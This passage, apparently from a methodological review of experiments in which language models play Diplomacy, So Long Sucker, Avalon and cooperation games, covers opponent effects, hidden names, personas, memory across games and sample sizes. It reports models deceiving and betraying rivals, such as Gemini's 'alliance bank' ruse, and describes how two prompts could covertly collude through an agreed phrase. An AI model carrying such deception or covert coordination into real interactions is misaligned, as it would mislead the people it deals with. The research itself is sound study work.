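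Other rankings also change with the test. In the population of language models, GPT-4o came last with 3.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 for o3-mini. Yet GPT-4o won SPIN-Bench's solo test, which o3-mini failed. The harnesses differed, and the solo test was a single game, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the opponents.

A model's score against six copies of one opponent may not hold at a mixed table. Copies share their weaknesses, so a player who finds a weakness can use it against all six. A model that attacks with all its units might easily beat six passive rivals but collapse as soon as one neighbour moves into its empty home centres. In a no-press game, the six copies may also understand each other's signals better than the lone player does, which would hurt that player.

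Mixed tables can include a second strong player, which this design leaves out. For example, model X might score 40 per cent against six copies of a weak model, and model Y 30 per cent. If X and Y then play at the same table with five weak players, X may still do better. But the weak players may also unite against X because it grows faster, which would help Y. We can't tell from the separate scores which will happen.

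The test should also run in both directions. Model P might score 20 per cent alone among six copies of Q, and Q might score 20 per cent alone among six copies of P. Each beats the equal share of one-seventh when it plays alone, so neither result shows that one model is stronger. Xu and colleagues ran their pairings both ways, but Duffy and colleagues' benchmark runs in only one direction.

### Opponents and game length in So Long Sucker

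A small experiment from January 2026 suggests how much opponents can change a model's behavior. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B played a total of 162 games of So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Four players each start with a few chips and have to form alliances to survive, but only one can win, so the winner eventually has to betray its allies.

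The ranking reversed in longer games. With three chips each, games lasted about 17 turns, and GPT-OSS won 67 per cent of them, against 9 per cent for Gemini. With seven chips each, games lasted about 54 turns, and Gemini won 90 per cent, GPT-OSS won 10 per cent, and the other two won none. The experimenter concluded that short tests underestimate how well a model can deceive.

The reversal is large, but Gemini's 90 per cent also reflects weak competition. One person who played the game against Kimi K2 reported that it kept misstating who held which chips, and such mistakes probably hurt a player more in a long game than in a short one. The result is a reason to doubt that Diplomacy games stopped in 1907 would rank models the same way as games stopped in 1925.

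Against other models, Gemini repeatedly offered to hold its allies' chips in an "alliance bank", then closed the bank and kept the chips. It never mentioned the bank in the 16 of 162 games where all four players were copies of Gemini. Those players instead referred 377 times, about 24 times a game, to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns fairly, and each won roughly a quarter of the games.

The experimenter thinks Gemini exploits weaker players and cooperates with its equals. But four copies of Gemini tend to make and accept similar proposals, so they could start taking turns without any of them judging the others' ability. A game with two copies of Gemini and two weaker models would help decide between these explanations. If Gemini cheated the weaker models but kept its agreements with its copy, its behavior would depend on whom it was dealing with.

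Duffy and colleagues saw a comparable change in Diplomacy, where Kimi-K2 wrote aggressive messages to weaker opponents and became much more restrained against stronger ones. The researchers think Kimi-K2 may be modelling its opponents. It may also be reacting to the board, since a player with fewer centres has less to threaten with.

### Why players should not know each other's names

If a player knows which model holds each seat, it can act on what it has read about that model instead of what happens in the game. It might trust a model with a reputation for honesty, or favour one with its own name. In a series of tournaments, it could also take revenge for an earlier game or keep up an old alliance.

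Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an online Diplomacy league for programs, assigns the seven countries using a random seed. Players address each other only by country, such as "FRANCE" or "RUSSIA", and don't see entry names, so they can't recognise an ally from an earlier game.

The league also holds the model constant. An entry is only a prompt, and Anthropic's Claude plays every seat that follows one, so differences between entries come from the prompts. If no power wins outright, a player's score is its share of the supply centres, so a player that gives centres to an ally at the end lowers its own score. Players can also attach formal pledges to their letters, and the software checks these pledges against their orders.

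Hidden names matter because one person can enter several prompts. After round 475, one entrant's two prompts held first and second place. If the two could see each other's names, telling them to cooperate would be enough to turn a seven-player game into two against five. Because players write in free text, an entrant could still have both prompts open their letters with an agreed phrase so they recognize each other. Nothing suggests that this entrant did so.

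Country names carry associations from a model's training text, so a model may play Russia differently from Italy. This could explain why R1's manner changed with its country in Every's games. Neutral labels such as "Power 3" would reduce this effect, though a model could probably still recognise the standard map.

### Personas

Some experimenters give players a persona, a short description of a character to play. If a persona always goes with the same seat, its effect can't be separated from the seat's. Suppose Russia's player is always a ruthless conqueror, Italy's is always a cautious diplomat, and Russia wins twice as often. The persona might be the cause, but Russia also won twice as often as Italy in Powell's collection, where nobody had assigned personas. It's also possible that ruthlessness helps Russia but would hurt Italy's chances.

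The remedy is to rotate personas through the seats as well. With seven personas and one model, seven games are enough to put each persona in each country once. If the models differ too, the experimenter has to vary model, persona and seat separately, so the number of games grows quickly.

A persona may also change how a model writes without changing what it does. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested this in PERIL, a game of conquest modelled loosely on Risk. They chose 50 very different personas, including a geopolitical strategist, a retired CIA officer and a young child laughing at a street performer. They paired the personas at random for 1,225 two-player games per run, so that no persona's results depended on one fixed opponent.

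Before the first turn, the language models, in character, set the weights for a list of simple rules, such as attacking when they had at least twice as many units. During the game, the software rather than the models picked moves at random, favouring those with higher weights.

Licato and colleagues compared two ways of setting the weights. In the direct method, the model read the persona and the rules and gave a number for each weight. In the other, it answered a questionnaire in character, with statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." A fixed key, which the model never saw, converted the answers into weights.

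Another model had rated how strategic each persona sounded. When GPT-4o answered the questionnaire, these ratings correlated moderately with success in the game, at 0.49 in one run and 0.40 in the other. With the direct method, the correlations were close to zero, at 0.08 and 0.05. In the first questionnaire run, the strategist came first and the child last, although a person afraid of throwing things away came fifth.

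The effect on individual personas was less dependable. Their final rankings correlated at only 0.28 between the two questionnaire runs, which Licato and colleagues found puzzling, and at 0.52 between the two direct runs. The questionnaire may therefore show that strategic-sounding personas do better on the whole, but it can't reliably predict which of two personas will do better.

The study suggests that a character description has little effect on decisions until something turns it into concrete preferences about moves. This fits the prompt experiments of Duffy and colleagues, in which blunt instructions to attack changed play a great deal. But PERIL's players fixed their weights at the start and never negotiated. In Diplomacy, a persona could also affect play through its messages, because a player who sounds ruthless may frighten its neighbours into allying against it even if its orders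 are no different from anyone else's.

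## Repeated games in which players keep memories

People who play Diplomacy with the same group for years get better at the game and learn who breaks promises. Tournaments between language models usually leave out this learning across games, but some researchers run campaigns in which players carry notes from one game into the next.

Only the first of these three studies uses a territory game. In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built a Diplomacy agent that improves by playing against copies of itself and storing the games. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had the same five players play Avalon, a game of hidden roles, 50 times. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the past players could see in four simple cooperation games with no board.

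### How notes pass from one game to the next

The harness supplies the players' memory, so the researcher decides what players write down, which notes they see again, and whether the notes identify rivals.

Richelieu, the agent of Guan and colleagues, stores the position, the messages, all the orders and its own sub-goal, such as weakening Russia, for every turn. It shortens this record and scores the sub-goal by how things turned out. It keeps revising the score as the game goes on until it adopts a fundamentally different goal, so that later decisions don't affect the earlier goal's score. In a new game, the agent first proposes a sub-goal, and the software searches the store for turns with a similar position and goal. Because the prompt has limited room, the software adds only the closest matches to it, along with their results and scores. The model uses them to improve its sub-goal.

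In Ellawela's Avalon games, the software reveals everyone's role at the end. Each player then writes two or three sentences about its own performance and a brief observation about every other player. In the next game, each player sees its last three self-assessments and the accumulated observations about each rival. If the software keeps every observation, a player in game 50 reads up to 49 notes on each of its four rivals but only three on its own play.

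Liu and colleagues' players write no notes at all. The software copies the moves and points of the most recent rounds into the prompt.

| Study | Game | What players carry forward | How the software chooses it | Does it identify rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Diplomacy | Summaries of past turns, with a score for the goal | Most similar position and goal | Not from game to game |
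| Ellawela | Avalon | Self-assessments and notes on each rival | Last three self-assessments, accumulated notes on rivals | Yes, by name |
| Liu and colleagues | Four games of cooperation | A log of moves and points | The latest 0 to 80 rounds | Yes, the partners never change |

Richelieu rates how truthful each rival has been, but Guan and colleagues keep this rating only in short-term memory. The agent can therefore learn that allies tend to turn on a power in a certain position, but not that a particular player tends to lie.

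Researchers often change which model plays which country between Diplomacy games. A note that Italy broke its word is then misleading if another model plays Italy in the next game, and that model may be punished for a betrayal it had nothing to do with. To study reputation, researchers have to give each player a permanent name besides its country. If they only want to know whether players improve, they should remove the names, for the same reason that the Cogplomacy league hides them.

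### Skill, reputation and habit

If a player finishes the first game of a campaign with four supply centres and the tenth with nine, it may have become more skilled at the game in general. For example, it might have kept a note that an empty home centre invites attack, which is useful against any opponent.

A language model's results may change over repeated games because its rivals have come to trust it. Players that remember each other can reward a loyal ally or take revenge on a traitor, but this affects results only while the same rivals keep meeting.

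A third possibility is that all the players have fallen into a habit. If they agree on peace in the opening turn and note that it went well, they will probably do and note the same in the next game. After ten games, everyone may be opening peacefully only because everyone did so before. The player with nine centres may simply have a starting position that benefits from peace.

Researchers can't use the final score to distinguish between these explanations. If all seven players keep notes, the score can't even show whether the group has improved, because their average score stays the same however well they learn to play. To measure skill, researchers have to test players against opponents that don't change.

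### Richelieu and its stored games

Guan and colleagues filled the memory of their Diplomacy agent, Richelieu, by having copies of it play all seven countries, and then tested it against Meta AI's Cicero. Richelieu ran on GPT-4 in the main tests. To measure what each part of the agent contributed, they added the parts one at a time and played three copies of Richelieu against four of Cicero. A country counts as defeated if it loses all its supply centres or if another country wins outright.

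| Version of the agent | Outright wins | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| + judging who is a friend or an enemy | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| + setting sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| + checking rivals' sincerity in negotiations | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| + revising sub-goals with stored turns | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| + filling the store through self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

The two memory steps, which came last, account for 2.9 of the 6.3 points gained in win rate. Setting sub-goals added nearly as much by itself and cut defeats more than any other step. These figures might change if the parts were added in another order, since stored turns can improve sub-goals only in an agent that sets them.

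The finished Richelieu agent only just beat Cicero. When Richelieu held four countries, they won 6.8 per cent of their games, against 6.0 for Cicero's. When it held three, the figures were 6.7 and 6.1. Guan and colleagues say they typically played 1,000 games per comparison, and gaps this small could plausibly arise by chance over that many games. The two agents were probably about equally strong.

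The better evidence that memory helps comes from repeating the experiment with other language models. As the store of past games grew, GPT-4 went from 1.5 points behind Cicero to 0.7 ahead, and Llama 3 went from 2.3 points behind to almost level. Two Chinese models, Spark Desk and ERNIE Bot, went from 3 and 4 points behind to 0.7 and 1.6 behind. All four gained a little over two points, which would be unlikely if the stored games had no effect.

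These gains probably reflect skill. Richelieu learned by playing copies of itself, so it could not have learned from those games whom to trust or punish in the test against Cicero. The lessons still helped against this very different opponent.

The improvement stopped after a while. Guan and colleagues say this is because new games bring fewer new lessons and a large memory store returns near-duplicates. If the closest matches to the current position are almost the same turn, the model learns little more from all of them than from one.

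Guan and colleagues also compare how Richelieu played France in two similar positions, one before self-play and one after. Before self-play, it rejected Austria's peace offer and kept attacking while Russia went on to win. After self-play, it treated Russia as the main danger, made peace with Austria, and finished with the most centres. They chose the pair as an illustration, so it shows what a lesson could look like but not how often Richelieu learned one.

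### Fifty games of Avalon

Avalon is a game of secret teams. With five players, three are good and two are evil. Only the evil players and one good player, called Merlin, know who is on which side. In each round a leader proposes a team for a mission and everybody votes on it. Evil players on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The good side wins if three missions succeed, unless an evil player then guesses who Merlin is.

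All the players in Ellawela's study were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to low reasoning effort in the main campaign. Five of them, named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve, played 50 games in a row and drew new roles each time.

They used their notes. A keyword search of the discussions found 105 references to past games. In game 23, for example, Eve wanted Alice and Bob on the first mission because that pair "historically plays a bit more conservatively." (The keywords included ordinary phrases such as "usually" and "tends to", so some of the 105 may have had little to do with memory.)

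To find out whether reputations mattered, Ellawela counted the positive words in the notes players wrote about each other over the first 20 games. Alice received 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana together took 150 places on approved missions, 46 per cent more than the 103 taken by Bob and Eve. The difference is 38 per cent if the places leaders gave themselves are excluded.

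Players with good reputations were chosen more often, but the reputations may not have caused it. Praise depended heavily on the roles players drew. Bob's rivals called him "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he had a good role, and never after games in which he had an evil one. They knew his role when they wrote the notes, so the word may describe the role more than how he played. A player who drew good roles more often in the first 20 games would have collected more praise.

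GPT-5.1 might also prefer the name Alice, or the first name on a list. Ellawela's 60 games without memory could settle this, since Alice's advantage should disappear there if it came from her reputation. He reports only who won, without making that comparison.

He compared those games with 60 others in which players kept memories, ten at each table size from five to ten players. The evil side won 48 of the 60 games without memory and 40 of the 60 with it. Good players may have benefited more from knowing everyone's habits, since evil players already know who their teammates are. But even if all 120 games were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, and games that share memories aren't independent. With memory, the evil side won the same number of games at five-player tables, one more at eight-player tables, and five instead of nine at nine-player tables.

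Late in the 50-game campaign, the players grew wary of their own notes. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had drawn an evil role, and Eve suggested a new pair for the same reason. Ellawela writes that such warnings then became standard practice. This shared habit is not evidence that any one player had improved. It also means that the early and late games were not samples of the same behavior.

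### Longer memory and less cooperation

Liu and colleagues tested how the amount of remembered history affects cooperation. In each of their four games, everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player can gain in the short run by exploiting the others:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the most points, and both get little if both defect.
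- In the Trust Game, both get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if they don't, but one of them can get 20 by cheating a partner who cooperates.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or pay it into a pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever made it takes a bonus of 2 from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

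The study used seven open models, all from 2025 or earlier, and each played only with copies of itself. Each run lasted up to 500 rounds. The prompt showed the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and gave the chance of another round as 99 per cent, so cooperation had time to become worthwhile. There were three runs per combination, for a total of 756.

The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

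| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3 | 93 | 58 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Trust Game | 1 | 51 | 32 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B, Trust Game | 15 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Trust Game | 5 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

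Players that can't see earlier rounds have no reason to return a favour, and most of them cooperated little. Showing them one or two rounds of history usually raised cooperation. With longer histories, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations.

Cooperation held steady in the other ten pairings of model and game. Five of these were in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B declined. Every model's cooperation declined in at least one game. Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated in three games, but in the Trust Game its cooperation rate fell from 51 per cent with two rounds of history to 7 per cent with 80.

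The count of 18 is rough. Liu and colleagues classed a combination as unaffected if cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more, but they included Qwen's Trust Game, where it dipped to 90. Mistral's Trust Game counts as a decline, although cooperation fell only from 38 to 35 per cent. The large declines are far too big to depend on how these borderline cases are classed.

### Is it the length of the memory or what is in it?

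Long prompts can confuse a model whatever they contain. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the Trust Game in the prompt but replaced all but the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves. Its last column comes from the main experiment, in which the prompt contained only two rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 10 real, 70 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | 2 real rounds only |
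|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 11 | 46 | 84 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 13 | 26 | 36 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 32 | 66 | 97 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 12 | 71 | 88 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 29 | 33 | 45 | 38 |

The prompt has the same number of rounds in the first four columns, so length alone can't explain the collapse. The content of the history matters a great deal. All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with two real rounds alone, so the false record led them to believe their partner was reliable.

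A variant with the Traveler's Dilemma supports this. When the invented rounds included bad ones as well as good ones, in about the same proportions as the real record, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was 3 per cent instead of 42 per cent, and Mistral's was 29 per cent instead of 52 per cent. The two Llama models almost always cooperated in both versions.

Players with a long history seem to act from something closer to habit than to the grudge-holding that Liu and colleagues describe. In the paper's count of words in the models' written reasoning, words such as "betray" and "punish" were about as frequent with 80 rounds of history as with 2, while words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. In round 256 of one Trust Game, Gemma wrote that it would keep choosing the uncooperative move because its partner always did. In round 500 of a Public Goods Game, GPT-OSS-20B's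 entire reasoning was a copy of the last line of the record. In these examples, neither model was plotting revenge or trying to break the pattern.

With 80 rounds of history, the models cooperated less in 17 of the 28 combinations when they had to reason in writing before each move than when they gave only the move. They cooperated more in four and equally in seven. The paper's example, Llama 3.3's cooperation falling from 100 to 7 per cent in the Trust Game, is the largest drop. Gemma's cooperation rose from 0 to 53 per cent in the Public Goods Game.

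Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B further on reasoning about future rounds of the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50 per cent to almost 100 in that game, and from 35 to 100 in the Trust Game, which it had not trained on. They take this as evidence that thinking about the future protects cooperation. But 98 per cent of the reasoning they selected ended in a cooperative move, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate.

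### What carries over to territory games

In the games of Liu and colleagues, everyone loses points when cooperation collapses. In Diplomacy the number of supply centres is fixed, and a player may benefit from no longer trusting a treacherous neighbour. Diplomacy players can also talk about a broken promise, find another ally, or eliminate the offender. So the decline in cooperation may not appear in a Diplomacy campaign, and if it did, it would not always be a mistake.

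The memory also takes a different form, since a campaign player reads a few sentences that it wrote after each game instead of a log of 80 moves. Such a summary might leave out small offences and make forgiveness easier. It might also turn one offence into a lasting verdict, such as "never trust this player", with no record of the circumstances. The experiments with logs can't show which effect is more likely.

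Models tend to continue whatever pattern the prompt contains, and this is the finding most likely to transfer. Duffy and colleagues saw something similar within single Diplomacy games, where the record of earlier orders influenced new ones.

Avalon is closer to Diplomacy in that players in both games have to choose partners. But an Avalon player lies because it drew an evil role, and it may draw a good one next time. A Diplomacy player chooses to break a promise, so a note about the broken promise is better evidence of what that player will do in the next game. Reputations should therefore matter at least as much in a Diplomacy campaign as in Avalon, if players have permanent names. Richelieu can't be used to confirm this, because its long-term memory leaves out rivals. The experiment on the Warring States map does combine territory with a campaign and stored notes.

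### Why games in a campaign are hard to compare

The order of games matters in a campaign, unlike in a tournament where players keep no notes between games. Game 8 of a campaign differs from game 1 even if the seats, models and prompts are identical, because the players have more notes to read.

Memory depth can vary along with the condition under study and be mistaken for its effect, which makes it a confounder. Suppose that a player keeps notes, finishes the first game of each campaign with four centres on average, and gains half a centre with each further game. A researcher plays one campaign of eight games with prompt A and two campaigns of four games with prompt B. The player averages 5.75 centres with prompt A and 4.75 with prompt B. Prompt A looks a full centre better, although both prompts are equally good and each had eight games. The difference comes from games 5 to 8, which only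 the first campaign reached.

Differences in how much players remember also matter within a game. Liu and colleagues paired a player that saw two rounds of Trust Game history with a copy that saw 80. In all five models they tested, the player with the longer history cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less. A player that joins a Diplomacy campaign halfway through might therefore behave differently from the others only because its notes are empty.

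Accidents in one game can also make players hostile in later ones. For example, Italy's player might promise to support an Austrian attack in the first game but write the order wrongly, so its unit holds and the attack fails. Austria's player notes that this rival abandons its allies, and in the second game it refuses an alliance and attacks first. The rival then notes that Austria's player is aggressive. By the fifth game the two could be bitter enemies because of a typing error.

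Liu and colleagues' runs suggest that accidents can have effects of this size. In the Traveler's Dilemma with 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three runs. This is possible only if the model cooperated nearly all the time in one run and hardly ever in the other two, although the model, prompt and game were the same in all three. Someone who saw only the cooperative run would have concluded that the model was cooperative, and more rounds of that run would not have corrected the mistake.

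Even averages over three runs can be unreliable. For the Public Goods Game played by three copies of GPT-OSS-20B, each with a memory of 80 rounds, the paper reports 5 per cent in the main experiment and 21 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22 points, in the comparison of groups with mixed memories.

### Controls for memory

The simplest control is to play the same games with memory switched off, as Ellawela did. If players with and without notes do equally well, the notes probably don't matter much. If the results differ, the researcher still doesn't know whether the cause is skill, reputation or habit. Further tests can help to separate them:

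| Test | If players gained skill | If players built reputations | If the table fell into a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat a player with its notes among strangers | It still does better | Its advantage disappears | It keeps the habit, which may now hurt it |
| Remove the names from all notes | Players still do better | Old friendships and feuds end | The habit continues |
| Start several new campaigns from nothing | Players improve in most of them | Different friends and enemies each time | Different habits, or the same one if the model favours it |

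Researchers should also compare results at equal memory depth, game 5 with game 5 and game 10 with game 10. This leaves very few games at each depth. One way to get more without running more campaigns is to stop a campaign after, say, five games, copy all the players' notes, and play 20 separate sixth games from those copies without adding to the notes. The 20 games reliably show how players with exactly these notes behave, but they can't be used to predict how another campaign would have turned out after five games, because all 20 follow the same first five games.

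To estimate how often reputations form, a researcher needs several independent campaigns for each condition, with the campaign rather than the game as the unit of analysis. Ellawela's 50-game series is one campaign, so it can show that reputations may form among copies of GPT-5.1 but not how often they do. The same study has a similar weakness in its test of how often evil players let early missions succeed to win trust, which used six games at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Evil players used this tactic in none of the six low-effort games, but in 36 per cent of all five-player games at that level. If players carried notes between the six games, a single habit could explain all six results.

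The most informative test may be to swap memory banks, the stored notes that players bring to a game. Suppose model P scores 20 per cent after its campaign and model Q scores 10. The researcher swaps their notes, first changing the names in them because P might otherwise read a warning about itself, and both models play the same opponents again. If Q now scores 19 and P scores 11, the difference came from the notes. If the scores don't change, it came from the models. Results in between would mean that both matter, or that one model makes poor use of notes written by another.

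None of the three studies swapped notes in this way. Liu and colleagues came closest by giving players invented histories, which also changed what a player remembered without changing the model or the game. A researcher could edit Diplomacy notes similarly, for example by deleting a single betrayal from one player's notes and checking whether that player allies with the betrayer in the next game.

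Campaigns also take time because their games have to run one after another, whereas games without memory can all run at once. Some of Every's public games took 36 hours, and a campaign of ten games that long would take 15 days. Separate campaigns can run in parallel, so five take no longer than one, though they cost five times as much.

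## How many games are enough

Most studies of language models at Diplomacy use few games. Duffy and colleagues ran 20 games per model in their benchmark, and Yao and colleagues ran each of their multi-model settings once. Whether that is enough depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect and on whether the games are independent.

### What games cost

A Diplomacy game costs about $12.50 with o3 in one seat and small models in the other six, and would cost around $80 with seven players as expensive as o3.

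Games other than Diplomacy cost similar amounts. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in Civilization V, a computer game in which eight players build empires over hundreds of turns. The models set the broad strategy, and the game's built-in AI moved the units. The 307 games cost about $10,500, or $34 each, and each took around 24 hours on four processor cores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled only 3 per cent of the models' seats but accounted for 23 per cent of the cost. The researchers could afford just 28 games with it and warn that its ratings may not have stabilised.

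In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), the podcast host Patel reports spending about $20,000, including the cost of building the software, on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game much like Avalon. Copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Patel takes this to mean that Astra wins about 92 per cent of games between the two.

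Games with people take a lot of time. The two dozen games that people played with Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* took the players over 200 hours in total.

### What ten games can show

A player that wins five games out of ten could have a true win rate far from 50 per cent. The true win rate is the share it would win over thousands of games under the same conditions. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

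| Result | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 wins in 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 wins in 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 5 wins in 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 9 wins in 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 50 wins in 100 | 40% to 60% |

A player that wins none of its ten games might still have a true win rate as high as 31 per cent, more than twice an equal share in a seven-player game, which is one win in seven. A player whose true win rate is one in seven wins none of ten games about a fifth of the time.

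Ten games can be enough to detect a very large effect. When Duffy and colleagues changed the prompt, Devstral-Small went from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. If the prompt made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 2 per cent of the time.

To plan a study, researchers choose the smallest difference they want to detect and work out how many games give them an 80 per cent chance of doing so. This chance is the study's power. The table uses the standard formula for comparing two win rates, with the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms.

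| True win rates under the two conditions | Games needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 1 in 7 and 3 in 7 | about 40 |
| 1 in 7 and 2 in 7 | about 130 |
| 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 | about 680 |

Confirming even a large improvement, such as doubling a player's win rate from one in seven to two in seven, takes about 260 games across the two conditions. Those games would cost about $3,250 with o3 in one seat, and more than Patel's whole budget of $20,000 with equally expensive models in all seven.

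A study needs fewer games if it compares a player with a known standard, such as the one win in seven expected of a player that faces six copies of an equally strong opponent. About 60 games are then enough to detect a win rate of two in seven, if the player rotates through the seats and every game has a single winner. Games between two teams require even fewer, because a team is expected to win half its games against an equal opponent, and winning nine out of ten would be unusual.

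### Patterns that chance produces

Researchers often notice in a table of winners that one country did very well under one prompt. If all seven seats were equally strong and the prompts had no effect, a particular seat, say Russia, would have only a 0.8 per cent chance of winning five or more of ten games under a particular prompt. But any of the seven seats could do it, so the chance that some seat does is between 5 and 6 per cent. With four prompts and ten games under each, the chance that it happens at least once is about 20 per cent.

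One in five such studies would therefore find, by chance alone, a country that "dominates" under one prompt. Unequal seats make this more likely. A seat with a true win rate of 25 per cent wins at least five of ten games about 8 per cent of the time. Rotating the seats doesn't prevent these chance streaks.

Researchers can avoid mistaking an accidental pattern for a real effect by stating in advance which seat and which prompt they expect to stand out. If they notice a pattern only afterwards, they can play ten new games under that prompt. A real effect should appear again, but an accidental one usually won't.

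### Games that share a memory

All these figures assume independent games, and the games of a campaign aren't independent. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they question several people from one household, and they correct for it with a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of games in the campaign, and the correlation ρ measures how much more alike two games from the same campaign are than two from different campaigns. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if every game in a campaign ends the same way. Dividing the number of games by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent games.

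For a campaign of ten games with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The ten games are therefore worth 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7 independent ones. Making the campaign longer adds very little:

| Games in the campaign | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

A researcher who can pay for 40 games would do much better to run eight campaigns of five games than a single campaign of 40. If the correlation between games in the same campaign is 0.3, the eight campaigns are worth about 18 independent games and the single campaign about three.

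The formula assumes that every pair of games in a campaign is equally correlated. Games played close together are probably more alike than games played far apart, so a long campaign may provide somewhat more information than the table suggests. The correlation of 0.3 is only an example, and researchers need several campaigns under the same condition to estimate the real value.

Researchers can avoid guessing how strongly games in the same campaign are correlated by treating each campaign as a single observation. Suppose a researcher runs four campaigns with prompt A and four with prompt B, and gives each campaign one number, such as a player's average final supply centres. There are 70 ways to divide eight campaigns into two groups of four. If the prompts make no difference, all 70 are equally likely. Only two of them put the four highest numbers under the same prompt, so a result that clear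 has a p-value of 2/70, or about 3 per cent.

| Campaigns per condition | Ways to divide them | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 3 | 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 70 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.8% |

If each campaign counts as one observation and the groups are equal, a study needs at least four campaigns per condition to reach significance at the usual 5 per cent level. With four, every campaign under one prompt has to do better than every campaign under the other. Five per condition allow a slight overlap. With one per condition, no result can be significant, however many games the campaign contains. Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran one campaign per condition on the Warring States map but used tests that count each game separately.

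### What happens when researchers repeat an experiment

Few researchers repeat a whole experiment to see whether they get the same answer. Xie, Wang and colleagues did so in *MEMO* (ICML 2026), using five two-player games: two bargaining games, two card games and a small board game. In each run, GPT-4o-mini played 50 rounds of a game against each of three other models. Over three runs with the standard prompt, its average win rate was 25.1 per cent, and the standard deviation between runs was 44.9 per cent of that average.

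They then had the model improve its own prompt. Eight versions of the prompt competed in 2,000 practice games, the model wrote down lessons from the games, and the software kept the versions that won most reliably. The average win rate rose to 49.5 per cent, and the spread between runs fell to 6.4 per cent of that average.

Xie and colleagues conclude that small early deviations grow over a game and make results unstable. That may be true, but much of the first figure could be luck. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o-mini won only 0.3 per cent of its games of Briscola, an Italian card game. With an average this low, a single extra win makes the spread very large relative to the average. With 150 independent games per run, luck alone would give a spread of about 150 per cent of the average in Briscola and 10 to 16 per cent in each of the other games. Averaged over the five games, this is about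 40 per cent, close to the figure the paper reports.

This explanation holds if the reported spread is an average over the five games. The results table labels it that way, but elsewhere the paper defines it as the spread of each run's overall win rate, and luck would account for only about 6 per cent of that. Under either definition, three runs are too few to measure a spread well, since the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

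Their test of prompts has clearer consequences for rankings, because the order of the models often reversed from one prompt to another. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played each other at Kuhn Poker, which has only three cards. The researchers repeated the tournament with five prompts that gave the same rules in different styles: a gladiator's arena, a technical system, a spiritual temple, a friendly game night and a spy mission. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of models in the same order. It is 1 if all the pairs agree and −1 if all are reversed. If 12 of the 15 pairs agreed and three were reversed, it would be (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.6.

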